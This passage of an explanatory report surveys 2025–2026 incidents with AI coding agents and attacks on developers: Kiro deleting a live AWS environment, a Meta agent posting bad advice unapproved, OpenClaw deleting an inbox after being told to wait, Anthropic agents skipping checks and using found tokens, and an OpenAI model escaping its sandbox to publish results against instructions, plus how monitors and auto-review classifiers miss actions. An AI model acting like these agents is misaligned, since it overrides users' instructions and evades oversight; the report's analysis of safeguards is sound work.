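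In *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025), Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, rejects even this method's premise that incidents happen because of errors that a review can find and fix. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) picks out his best argument, that systems running well are also full of defects. The broad role at AWS may have been one such defect. People could have used it for months without trouble, until an agent with the same permissions decided to delete something. On this view, the role and the agent's decision both contributed, and Amazon didn't have to choose between "user error" and "AI".

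Amazon went further and called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. That doesn't make it equally likely. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but most would hesitate before deleting something that customers were using. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which would be a good answer if it had included figures.

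So the engineer made, or at least inherited, a mistake and also lacked protection. The two problems suggest different remedies, and AWS mostly addressed the lack of protection.

### What AWS changed

Peer review can help because a colleague who hasn't been working with the agent all afternoon sees the request fresh, but much depends on what the colleague reviews. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access in the morning, that review comes too early to catch the agent's decision to delete something in the afternoon.

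Giving the agent fewer permissions is more dependable, and one team at AWS does this. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the engineers who run Kiro's servers use a Kiro agent to investigate alarms. The agent connects to AWS accounts with read-only credentials. It identifies the probable cause, posts its evidence and recommends a next step, and the engineer on call decides what to do. In one case, it had a diagnosis ready less than 14 minutes after a 2:30 a.m. alarm.

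Reading accounts for 96.9% of that agent's tool calls, so the restriction hinders the team little. It would be a greater hindrance in ordinary development, where an agent has to change things to be useful. But the engineers in the December incident seem to have wanted an agent to resolve a problem in a live system, and much of that work is diagnosis. They could have had Kiro investigate with read-only access and made the repair themselves.

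AWS previewed another remedy in December 2026, a service that gives each agent its own identity and credentials. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes the principle behind it, that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". The service should make it easier to trace what an agent did, but it would not have prevented the Kiro outage by itself, because the person Kiro was working for already had too much access. KBY Technologies similarly notes that an agent running under a broad role gets everything the role allows, whatever its identity is called.

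### Bad advice at Amazon's shopping site

Amazon used the phrase "user error" again in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. A briefing note for an engineering meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also described safeguards for some new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established".

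According to a later Fortune article (2026), CNBC found that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion looks bad, but the line may have been an early guess that turned out wrong.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

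The company's own defence acknowledged that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have", which describes a missing safeguard. Engineers have long followed bad wiki pages, and a well-designed system limits the damage one engineer can do as a result. The AI tool may have made the old page more convincing, since a newly written answer doesn't show how old its source is.

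### The security alert at Meta

A similar incident at Meta in the same month put private data at risk. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information first reported the incident, drawing on internal communications and an incident report.

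An AI agent at Meta gave incorrect advice, and an employee followed it. As a result, employees without authorisation could access systems holding sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta confirmed the incident and told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". The company also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. These statements offer some reassurance, but they come from Meta, and a user might reasonably object to strangers at the company being able to open their records at all.

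Many retellings are unreliable. Tech Jack Solutions says the employee mistook the agent's post for a human colleague's, which Meta contradicts, and calls Sev 1 the highest severity level. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, treats the engineer who used the agent and the one who followed its advice as the same person. A machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* identifies the tool as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but The Information described it only as similar to OpenClaw. None of the better accounts describes the advice, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether a careful engineer should have spotted the mistake.

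Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes the company's statement to The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta added that the engineer would have avoided the problem if they had "known better, or did other checks". The agent's post was labeled as coming from an AI, and the engineer's reply on the thread showed that they understood this.

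The first part of that defence is too generous to the agent. Posting in public was an action, and the engineer who asked for the analysis hadn't approved it. If the agent had sent the answer to that engineer as a private draft, the engineer would have had a chance to catch the mistake before anyone else read it.

Meta's claim that the agent didn't expose the data is better supported. A person made the change that exposed it, so "rogue AI agent" is a poor description of the whole event. But the usual safeguards, such as sandboxes, permission prompts and narrow credentials, restrict what an agent does. They don't apply when an engineer reads an agent's advice and types the command, which then runs with the engineer's own permissions. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

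In this respect the engineer at Meta was in the same position as anyone who follows bad advice from a chatbot. But a chat user who takes bad advice about privacy settings might expose a photo album, while this engineer could expose a large company's data to people who weren't supposed to see it.

The notice that the post came from an AI seems to have had very little effect. Like the risk labels in OpenAI's products, it warned someone who then went ahead anyway. A check on the change itself would probably have worked better. For example, Meta could require a second person to approve any change that gives many more employees access to user data. This would also guard against bad advice from a colleague or an old wiki, without the engineer having to guess which advice was bad.

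### Summer Yue's inbox

When a company says an engineer should have known better, it implies that a more knowledgeable person would have been safe. An incident in February 2026 is a small test of that idea because it happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people want.

Yue was trying out OpenClaw, an agent that can connect to email and many other services. It worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent started deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to from her phone. She had to run to the Mac mini it was working on "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote on X.

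TechBriefly reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete them. Both accounts are based on Yue's own posts.

Yue believes that the size of her real inbox caused the failure. OpenClaw condenses older text when its context fills up, a process called compaction. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she said compaction dropped her instruction to wait. Claude Code's auto mode has the same weakness. Her explanation fits the facts, since the test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, but it is still an inference. The agent's apology and promise that it wouldn't happen again don't help confirm it.

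404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". That seems too harsh. She had tried the agent somewhere harmless, watched it for weeks, and given it a clear instruction before connecting anything important. Many people would call that good practice. Her test failed to protect her because the test inbox was too small to expose the problem, and she had no particular reason to suspect this.

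Yue's general knowledge of alignment didn't tell her how OpenClaw handled a full context. Someone who knew the product well might have foreseen the problem and kept the agent away from a large inbox. 3DTested's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that repeated commands to stop had no effect and that Yue had to shut the agent down by hand, so even that knowledge might not have helped once the deletions had begun.

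The larger problem was that the agent never asked Yue for permission to delete her inbox. She could certainly have recognised what such a request meant. Her only safeguard was a sentence that disappeared from the agent's context.

Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make just by reading messages. If she had given OpenClaw permission to read her mail but not delete it, assuming that her email service and the tool allowed this, the worst result would have been bad suggestions. Because this limit is outside the model, it would not have depended on her attention or the agent's memory. Kiro's own team uses the same arrangement for its alarms.

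IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that after Yue's post spread, some people argued that if a senior director at Meta could get into this trouble, less technical users would have little chance of stopping an agent. That is reasonable for users who already have such an agent running, but most less technical users wouldn't have installed an open-source agent and given it control of their email. Expertise makes people better at noticing trouble, but also more willing to try tools that can cause it. Yue's case alone can't show which effect is larger, but it does show that expecting engineers to know better is a weak way to protect anyone.

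### Acting, advising and the user's own data

The Kiro agent acted on a live system, the Meta agent advised someone who then acted, and Yue's agent acted on its user's own data. These differences affect which protection would have worked and who had agreed to the risk.

Narrower permissions for the agent would probably have prevented the deletions in the Kiro and OpenClaw cases. They might also have kept Meta's agent from posting on the forum, but they couldn't have stopped an engineer from following its advice. Companies that look only at what their agents can do will miss this kind of incident. It may also be harder to count, because engineers who type a bad command don't always mention that an agent suggested it.

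Yue chose the tool, decided what it could access, and lost her own messages. If people should be free to accept risks from AI agents, her case is about the easiest to defend, although she had no administrator to limit the agent's access and no colleague who had to approve its actions. The engineers at Amazon and Meta worked for companies that could impose such checks on everyone, and AWS did so after its outage. But their mistakes also affected other people. Customers in China couldn't look up their cloud costs, and Meta's users had no say in whether an engineer trusted a forum post.

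## Attacks on developers through their AI tools

Thieves repeatedly attacked developers between August 2025 and October 2026, unlike in the PocketOS, Amazon and Meta cases, where nobody attacked the engineers. They often tampered with software that developers install. This is called a supply-chain attack because the harmful code arrives through a source the victim already trusts. Such attacks are older than coding agents, so the presence of an AI product in one doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

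### Why attackers choose developers

An attacker who compromises one developer's machine can gain access to many others. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) lists what a single piece of malware searched for in May 2026: keys to cloud accounts, tokens for the code host GitHub, private keys for logging in to servers, the contents of the developer's password manager if it was unlocked, and tokens for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Someone who steals an npm token may be able to publish a new version of a package, and everyone who installs that version runs the thief's code.

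Unlike an office worker's stolen password, which mostly exposes what that worker can see, a stolen publishing token also exposes strangers.

AI tools have given thieves another target: account keys, which let software use a model at the owner's expense. A thief can use a stolen key or sell it. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group, UNC6780, that steals AI credentials. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group tampers with open-source packages, collects victims' credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google also found a server with a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

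Google gives two reasons why coding tools have become such a target. Companies now use far more open-source components made for AI, such as MCP servers, and each one gives attackers another thing to tamper with. Assistants have also sped up development, so people probably look less closely at the packages they install. The second reason is an inference, but it fits what developers say about how they review an agent's actions.

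### The Cursor marketplace breach

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace that Cursor runs for its code editor. An extension is an add-on, and this one lets people use Claude Code inside the editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack back through a supplier:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses, a key to some stored data. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied the data.
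2. The data consisted of records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of them contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. Those credentials got the attacker into some of the online services that Cursor uses to run its business. They held archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. With one of the credentials stolen along the way, the attacker placed the altered extension directly in the storage that serves the marketplace.

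*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches at Fireworks. The company discovered one on 6 October, and the other began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. Cursor doesn't specify which breach exposed its key.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, first published on the day of the attack, the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day and could have received the malware. The attacker could probably have entered the computers of far fewer.

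The extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. It also sent out details about the machine and its user, such as the username, the email address attached to the user's code, and the names of environment variables. Developers often keep keys in those variables, but the extension did not collect their values.

Several things limited the damage. Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which an extension doesn't have on most Macs and Windows computers. The attacker had also made mistakes in the code. Cursor worked with the cloud provider hosting the attacker's server to take it offline. Cursor releases its editor from a separate system that the attacker never reached, so ordinary updates weren't compromised.

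It was lucky that the attacker made mistakes. Requiring administrator rights was a real safeguard, but it is an ordinary operating system feature unrelated to AI.

People who had got Claude Code from other sources were safe. In *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, Rojas (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that the altered copies never appeared in its extension marketplace and that the npm version of Claude Code was unaffected. Anthropic's systems were not compromised either.

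Removing an altered copy of the extension wasn't enough. Even where remote login failed, the extension left behind the attacker's login key and a program that kept trying to reconnect. Cursor published scripts to remove these and told affected users to replace any credentials that the attacker could have reached from their machines. Cursor at first named only version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312, so someone who checked only the version number on the first day could have wrongly concluded that their machine was clean.

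Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November and blocked it. By then, Cursor had begun replacing credentials, and it eventually replaced all those in use across its internal systems, including ones with no sign of exposure. It also cut off Fireworks, rebuilt the marketplace and restricted where a stolen credential can be used from.

Of the changes, a wider search for secrets in Cursor's code repositories and other internal data best addresses the start of the chain. An agent's session record can contain whatever its tools return. If the agent opens a settings file to find out why a login test fails, the password in that file may go into the record. Cursor had permission to use these records for training because they came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that would have kept them out of this store. But a developer who agrees to help improve a model probably doesn't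 expect a password to end up in a supplier's storage.

Session records leaked for fewer than 0.05% of users, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had account keys exposed, but that was enough to let the attacker into Cursor's own services. The keys to those services presumably belonged to Cursor's staff, so the attacker may have gotten in through the company's own power users.

### Altered Nx packages in August 2025

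In the Cursor case, the attacker used an AI product's name to get malware installed. An attack 14 months earlier came through Nx, a tool for building and testing large software projects, and used AI agents already on developers' machines.

*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the Nx project's own account of an attack on its packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated workflows to steal its npm publishing token, then used the token to publish altered versions of several packages. These packages searched for sensitive data on the computers of people who installed them and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories, where anyone could read it.

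Strumpflohner reports that the attack lasted four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, reports just over five hours and estimates that thousands of developers may have been exposed. The stolen data included cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and keys for logging in to servers.

Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, found that the malware used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q for reconnaissance and data theft, in one of the first documented attacks of this kind. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that the malware launched these tools with an option that, much like bypass mode, switched off their built-in protections.

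The malware started a new session and chose its settings, so a developer's habits with permission prompts made little difference. Even someone who had read every prompt carefully for a year could be exposed.

It's harder to tell how much the agents added to the theft. The malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched for secrets without an agent, as the malware of May 2026 did. But an agent can look for anything valuable on a general instruction, so the attacker doesn't need to know where each developer keeps things. It also runs on the developer's own AI account, and a coding agent reading files on a developer's laptop doesn't look strange.

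Nx responded by adding manual approval for releases and switching to a system called Trusted Publishers to publish to npm. Nine months later, its team discovered that these protections didn't cover everything it published.

### From Nx Console to GitHub

Nx Console is the Nx project's extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that also works in editors built on it, including Cursor. In May 2026, the extension was part of an attack chain that ended inside GitHub. Hsu reconstructs the first part for Nx, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) covers the rest.

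| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **11 May** | An attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a separate open-source project. Just over an hour later, an Nx contributor installed one of them while working on a project outside Nx. The attacker was using the contributor's GitHub token within about a minute. |
| **18 May** | The attacker published an altered Nx Console under the contributor's name. Nx removed it within the hour. GitHub detected a compromised employee device the same day. |
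| **20 May** | GitHub announced the theft of internal repositories. |
| **26 May** | GitHub told customers who run its Enterprise Server software to replace a security key. |

Microsoft's marketplace sends a routine email whenever someone uploads a new version. An Nx maintainer happened to read the email about the fake release within minutes and knew that nobody had planned one. The altered version stayed on that marketplace for about 17 minutes and on a second one, Open VSX, which sends no such email, for about 36 minutes.

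Nobody knows how many people received it. Microsoft counted 28 installations, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's own data recorded about 6,000 activations, which may include some machines more than once. Microsoft's count may leave out automatic updates. When Hsu published the postmortem on 21 May, Nx and Microsoft were still trying to reconcile the figures.

A poisoned VS Code extension on one employee's device was enough to breach GitHub's internal codebase. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) cites the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who pointed out how much of a machine such an extension can access. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* explains that the extension collected secrets and access tokens from the employee's device. The attackers then reportedly offered GitHub's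 data for sale for upwards of $50,000.

The attackers claimed to have taken about 3,800 repositories. GitHub called this "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far, which supports the approximate number but does not confirm an exact count. On 29 May, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) gave the same figure without that qualification and identified the altered Nx Console as the entry point. GitHub promised a fuller report, but its statement still had no final count at the end of August.

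GitHub found no evidence that the thieves had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal repositories contained information from customers, such as excerpts from support conversations. Because of the theft, GitHub also replaced the key that proves an Enterprise Server update comes from GitHub. Administrators at its customers had to install the new key before they could install future updates, even if they had never used Nx.

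A comparison with Cursor shows that the number of victims can be a poor measure of the damage. Up to 5,000 people may have received the fake Claude Code extension, but Cursor's account describes no theft from their machines beyond basic details. The altered Nx Console may have reached far fewer people, but one of them had access to thousands of GitHub's repositories.

AI played almost no part in this chain, as far as these accounts show. Hsu names four causes and argues that removing any one would have stopped the attack:

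- TanStack's publishing system had a hole.
- The project in which the contributor was working had a rule against installing any package less than seven days old, but its installation software was too old to understand the rule and ignored it without a warning.
- The contributor's GitHub token was available to any program on the machine. Nx had a practice of keeping such tokens in a password manager, but nobody checked whether people followed it.
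- One person could release a new Nx Console without anyone else's approval. Nx already required a second person for its main products and had overlooked this one.

The second cause is the most uncomfortable, because somebody had already written the right rule. The package was 77 minutes old, so even a one-day wait would have blocked it. A setting like this, or like Claude Code's sandbox, is only reliable if somebody tests that it works or the software refuses to run without it.

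The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) lists the AI companies OpenAI and Mistral AI among the other victims of the TanStack attack. Their size and security teams did not protect them from a problem that began in someone else's package.

### The OpenCode breach and the price of a stolen key

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with models from several companies. Its Console service lets a team share access to those models. An administrator stores the team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which uses it on everyone's behalf, so developers never handle the key.

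Saving AI providers' keys in OpenCode workspaces is a sensible way to keep them off laptops, but it also puts many teams' keys in one place. On 16 October 2026, someone broke into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside AI providers. OpenCode emailed them to warn that the keys saved in their workspaces "may have been exposed", and it notified the three AI companies.

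The percentage is hard to convert into a number of people. OpenCode's chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers all of OpenCode, and the breach involved only Console.

OpenCode connected the incident to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes many requests. Stolen keys would let someone send those requests at other people's expense and under their names. If OpenCode is right about the motive, the attacker's target was the models, and the customers' accounts were a way to reach them.

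The owner of a stolen key can still end up with a very large bill. Google's incident responders call the hijacking of a company's access to AI models "LLMjacking". According to Greig, they found that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off access. These companies had large cloud accounts. A freelancer would usually lose less, but would also have less money to absorb the loss.

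A spending limit would cap that loss. The advice Poireault passes on includes setting one, restricting each key to a single project, and giving Console its own key instead of reusing one from a live product. Willison applied the same idea when he set a $5 budget for an experiment with Claude Code. A budget that small wouldn't stop anyone from stealing the key, but the thief would gain little from it.

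### What AI added

The four incidents have much in common with attacks on developers that involve no AI. In each one, an attacker stole a credential or abused trusted software, though the role of AI varied.

| Case | What AI contributed | Safeguards that bore on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nx packages, August 2025** | Agents that searched their owners' machines | A wait before installing new releases; a ban on bypass mode; fewer keys on the machine |
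| **Nx Console and GitHub, May 2026** | Almost nothing | A wait that actually worked; a second person's approval for releases; a token that other programs couldn't read |
| **OpenCode, October 2026** | Keys worth stealing | Spending limits; keys restricted to one project; closing the old system sooner |
| **Cursor, October 2026** | A trusted name for the malware, and session records that contained credentials | Removing secrets from stored records; checking extensions against the publisher's original; administrator rights |

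In the Cursor case, almost any popular extension would have worked as a disguise, and the attacker may have picked Claude Code only because many people install it. The session records are a better example of a new risk. Software companies have always accidentally stored secrets in logs, but a coding agent reads widely, so its records contain more that could leak. Its maker may also keep those records to train a model, which gives it more reason to share them with a supplier.

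The protections built into coding agents also didn't cover the fake extension, because its malware ran as soon as the editor loaded it, without any request from Claude. Even the strictest Claude Code safety settings would not have affected this attack.

Those protections applied in principle to the 2025 Nx attack, because it used real agents. An employer that disables bypass mode for its staff, as Claude Code now allows, might have stopped the agent from starting without its protections. A model could also refuse to search for other people's passwords. But auto mode might have helped less than hoped, because its classifier could have mistaken the malware's request for the user's.

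Even if the agent had refused completely, the rest of the malware would have kept running on the machine. Keeping little on the machine for malware to find is more dependable protection. A developer who installs packages inside a container or virtual machine with no valuable keys loses much less if a package is malicious. This also limits the damage from agents' mistakes, so it is more useful than a measure aimed at only one kind of attack.

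Waiting before installing new releases is easy and would have helped in both Nx cases, since the harmful versions were available for only hours or minutes. It might not have worked in the Cursor case, where the attacker altered copies of particular versions in the marketplace's storage. If those copies kept the originals' release dates, a minimum-age rule could have let them through. Checking that each file matched the one Anthropic had published would have worked better there, but it would have failed with Nx Console, because the attacker published through a real contributor's account and the upload passed Microsoft's automated checks.

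A company that makes every update wait a week is safer from a poisoned release but leaves known security holes open for longer. After the theft, GitHub advised Enterprise Server customers to prepare to install security updates more often in the coming months. A company with a waiting period needs an exception for urgent fixes and someone to decide which fixes are urgent.

Most of these attacks support the claim that power users are more exposed, because an ordinary chat user has no code editor for a fake extension to infect and usually no token for publishing software. The Fireworks breaches are a partial exception. Greig reports that they also affected some customers of Notion, a maker of note and document software that had used Fireworks for some of its AI features. Those customers could lose data through an AI supplier they had never chosen, much like the developers whose sessions Cursor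 had stored, though the breaches did not put malware on anyone's computer.

Developers could have prevented some of this, but less than their expertise would suggest. The people who received the fake Claude Code extension had followed the usual security advice by getting a well-known product from their editor's official marketplace, where the fake appeared under Anthropic's real identifier. Some may have received it by accepting an update.

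## Laboratory staff who use models before release

Someone who installs Codex or Claude Code gets a model that the vendor has finished testing. The vendor's own staff often start using a model before its release, while their colleagues are still finding out how it behaves. They also use it on the company's private code and computing clusters, so one bad command can interrupt the training of the next model. But their employer has a security team that can impose settings a freelancer is free to ignore.

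### What staff get before the public

Laboratories have a strong reason to give staff new models quickly. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, calling the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux wrote that productivity had risen enough to bring some plans forward by six months. Liberty also cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A researcher can't closely follow that much agent work.

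Astra was also an unusually risky model to use early. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the lower High level, but requires them during development for Critical models, whether or not the company plans to release them.

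OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), details the three stages of this process.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
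| **Staff use** | Employees, in their everyday work | The internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
| **Public release** | Individuals and organisations | Whatever its users connect | The model's training, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI treats the start of staff use as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. From that point, safety depends less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour.

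Staff already have the same filters as the public against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Later, before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, lets outside parties test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that staff use produced. Employees are therefore also testers, in effect, because part of the evidence that a model is fit for customers comes from how it behaved when they used it.

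### Incidents inside Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's public examples of overeager agents come from its own staff. The internal log that Anthropic described in March 2026 includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches. In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The token doesn't seem to have left the company, but anyone who could read that part of the cluster might have been able to act as the engineer.

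An agent also tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. Another, asked to "cancel my job", searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been a colleague's. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, an agent retried it with an option that skipped the check.

A freelancer's agent could make several of these mistakes too. What sets a laboratory apart is the shared cluster, where one person's agent can destroy many other people's work. In August, Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had blocked internally, and one of them threatened that kind of damage:

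- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train models.
- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude reached for a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

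The billing role might have done more lasting harm than the training jobs, though the training jobs are the most dramatic example. Engineers can often restart a training job from a saved point, but a role with too many permissions would have stayed in place after the session ended. The next agent to use that role would have inherited its permissions, much as Kiro did at Amazon.

The classifier worked in all of these cases, as would be expected of examples Anthropic chose for an announcement promoting auto mode. In March, it had missed 17% of the overeager actions in a test set taken from staff sessions. Anthropic gives no total for its internal incidents, so readers can't tell whether they became rarer once auto mode was the default for staff. Anthropic also doesn't say in the announcement whether staff can switch auto mode off.

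Incidents among staff can warn everyone else, but the warning doesn't always help. Anthropic's March article listed using "a credential it happened to find" as an example of overeager behaviour. The company had already documented this pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanies the model. A month after the article, Opus 4.6 used a token it found in an unrelated file to delete PocketOS's database.

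### Failures that testing had missed

The best evidence that staff use less proven models comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. A limited group used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing and more control over it, then restored limited access.

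The main problem was that this model often kept looking for a way around the sandbox when it was blocked, whereas earlier models usually gave up. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI had it compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only to Slack. The contest's rules called for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules instead of OpenAI's instruction, spent about an hour getting past the sandbox, and published its method.

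OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a technique for training small models, but closing the request couldn't make the technique private again. If the model had published a customer's data, OpenAI couldn't have made that private again either.

This example also makes it harder to distinguish an agent that oversteps from one that follows the wrong instructions. The model had two sets of instructions and followed the contest's rules, which strangers had written with no intent to trick it.

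Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient for two of the examples. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other OpenAI employees' machines, but failed. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Harm was avoided in both cases, but not because of the model's own restraint or the new safeguards.

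In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but several weeks of limited use is a short trial for a model that can work for days at a time.

### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

OpenAI has published far more than Anthropic about the settings its employees work under. The requirement to stay in a sandbox is one item on a longer list in the sample settings it released in May 2026.

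| | Outside developer, Codex defaults | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox** | On, but the developer can turn it off | On, and staff can't turn it off |
| **Network** | Off unless the developer allows it | Open to approved destinations, closed to blocked ones; unfamiliar ones need approval |
| **Web search** | Stored results, with live search available | Stored results only |
| **Login** | The developer's own account | OpenAI's company workspace only |
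| **Commands outside the sandbox** | The developer approves them | Some routine ones run freely; rules can block dangerous ones |
| **Activity records** | Exported only if someone turns this on | Available to the security team |

In some respects, the staff settings are looser. By default, commands run by an outside developer's agent have no network access, whereas an employee's agent can contact approved sites without asking. It can also run some harmless commands outside the sandbox, such as those for viewing proposed code changes. The main difference is that employees can't remove the sandbox, even if they find it annoying.

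OpenAI had reason to take that choice away. In April, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal users had let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another session with no sandbox and no approvals. Staff at the company that makes Codex had the same habits as Claude Code's customers, so knowing how an agent works evidently doesn't stop people from writing careless rules for it.

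By then, most staff use of the Codex desktop app had moved to Auto-review, in which a second model decides whether an action may leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The second model reviews the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times for the same work.

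The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and that it can't reliably stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. These limits matter more with an unreleased model because the company knows less about its intentions. By November, OpenAI generally required employees who use Codex to use Auto-review.

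OpenAI also monitors its internal agents. This monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic earlier in 2026 and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), all internal use involving tools by November. Staff give up privacy for some of this protection, since the sample settings record what they type to Codex. A freelancer who leaves the export of records off keeps her requests private, but nobody is likely to alert her when her agent starts acting strangely.

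Corporate customers can impose many of these rules on their own employees, and OpenAI published the settings partly to show them how. So staff at a careful company that buys Codex may work under similar controls while using a model that has had more testing. They are probably better protected than OpenAI's own engineers, who are better protected than someone working alone.

### The September pause and the review before staff use

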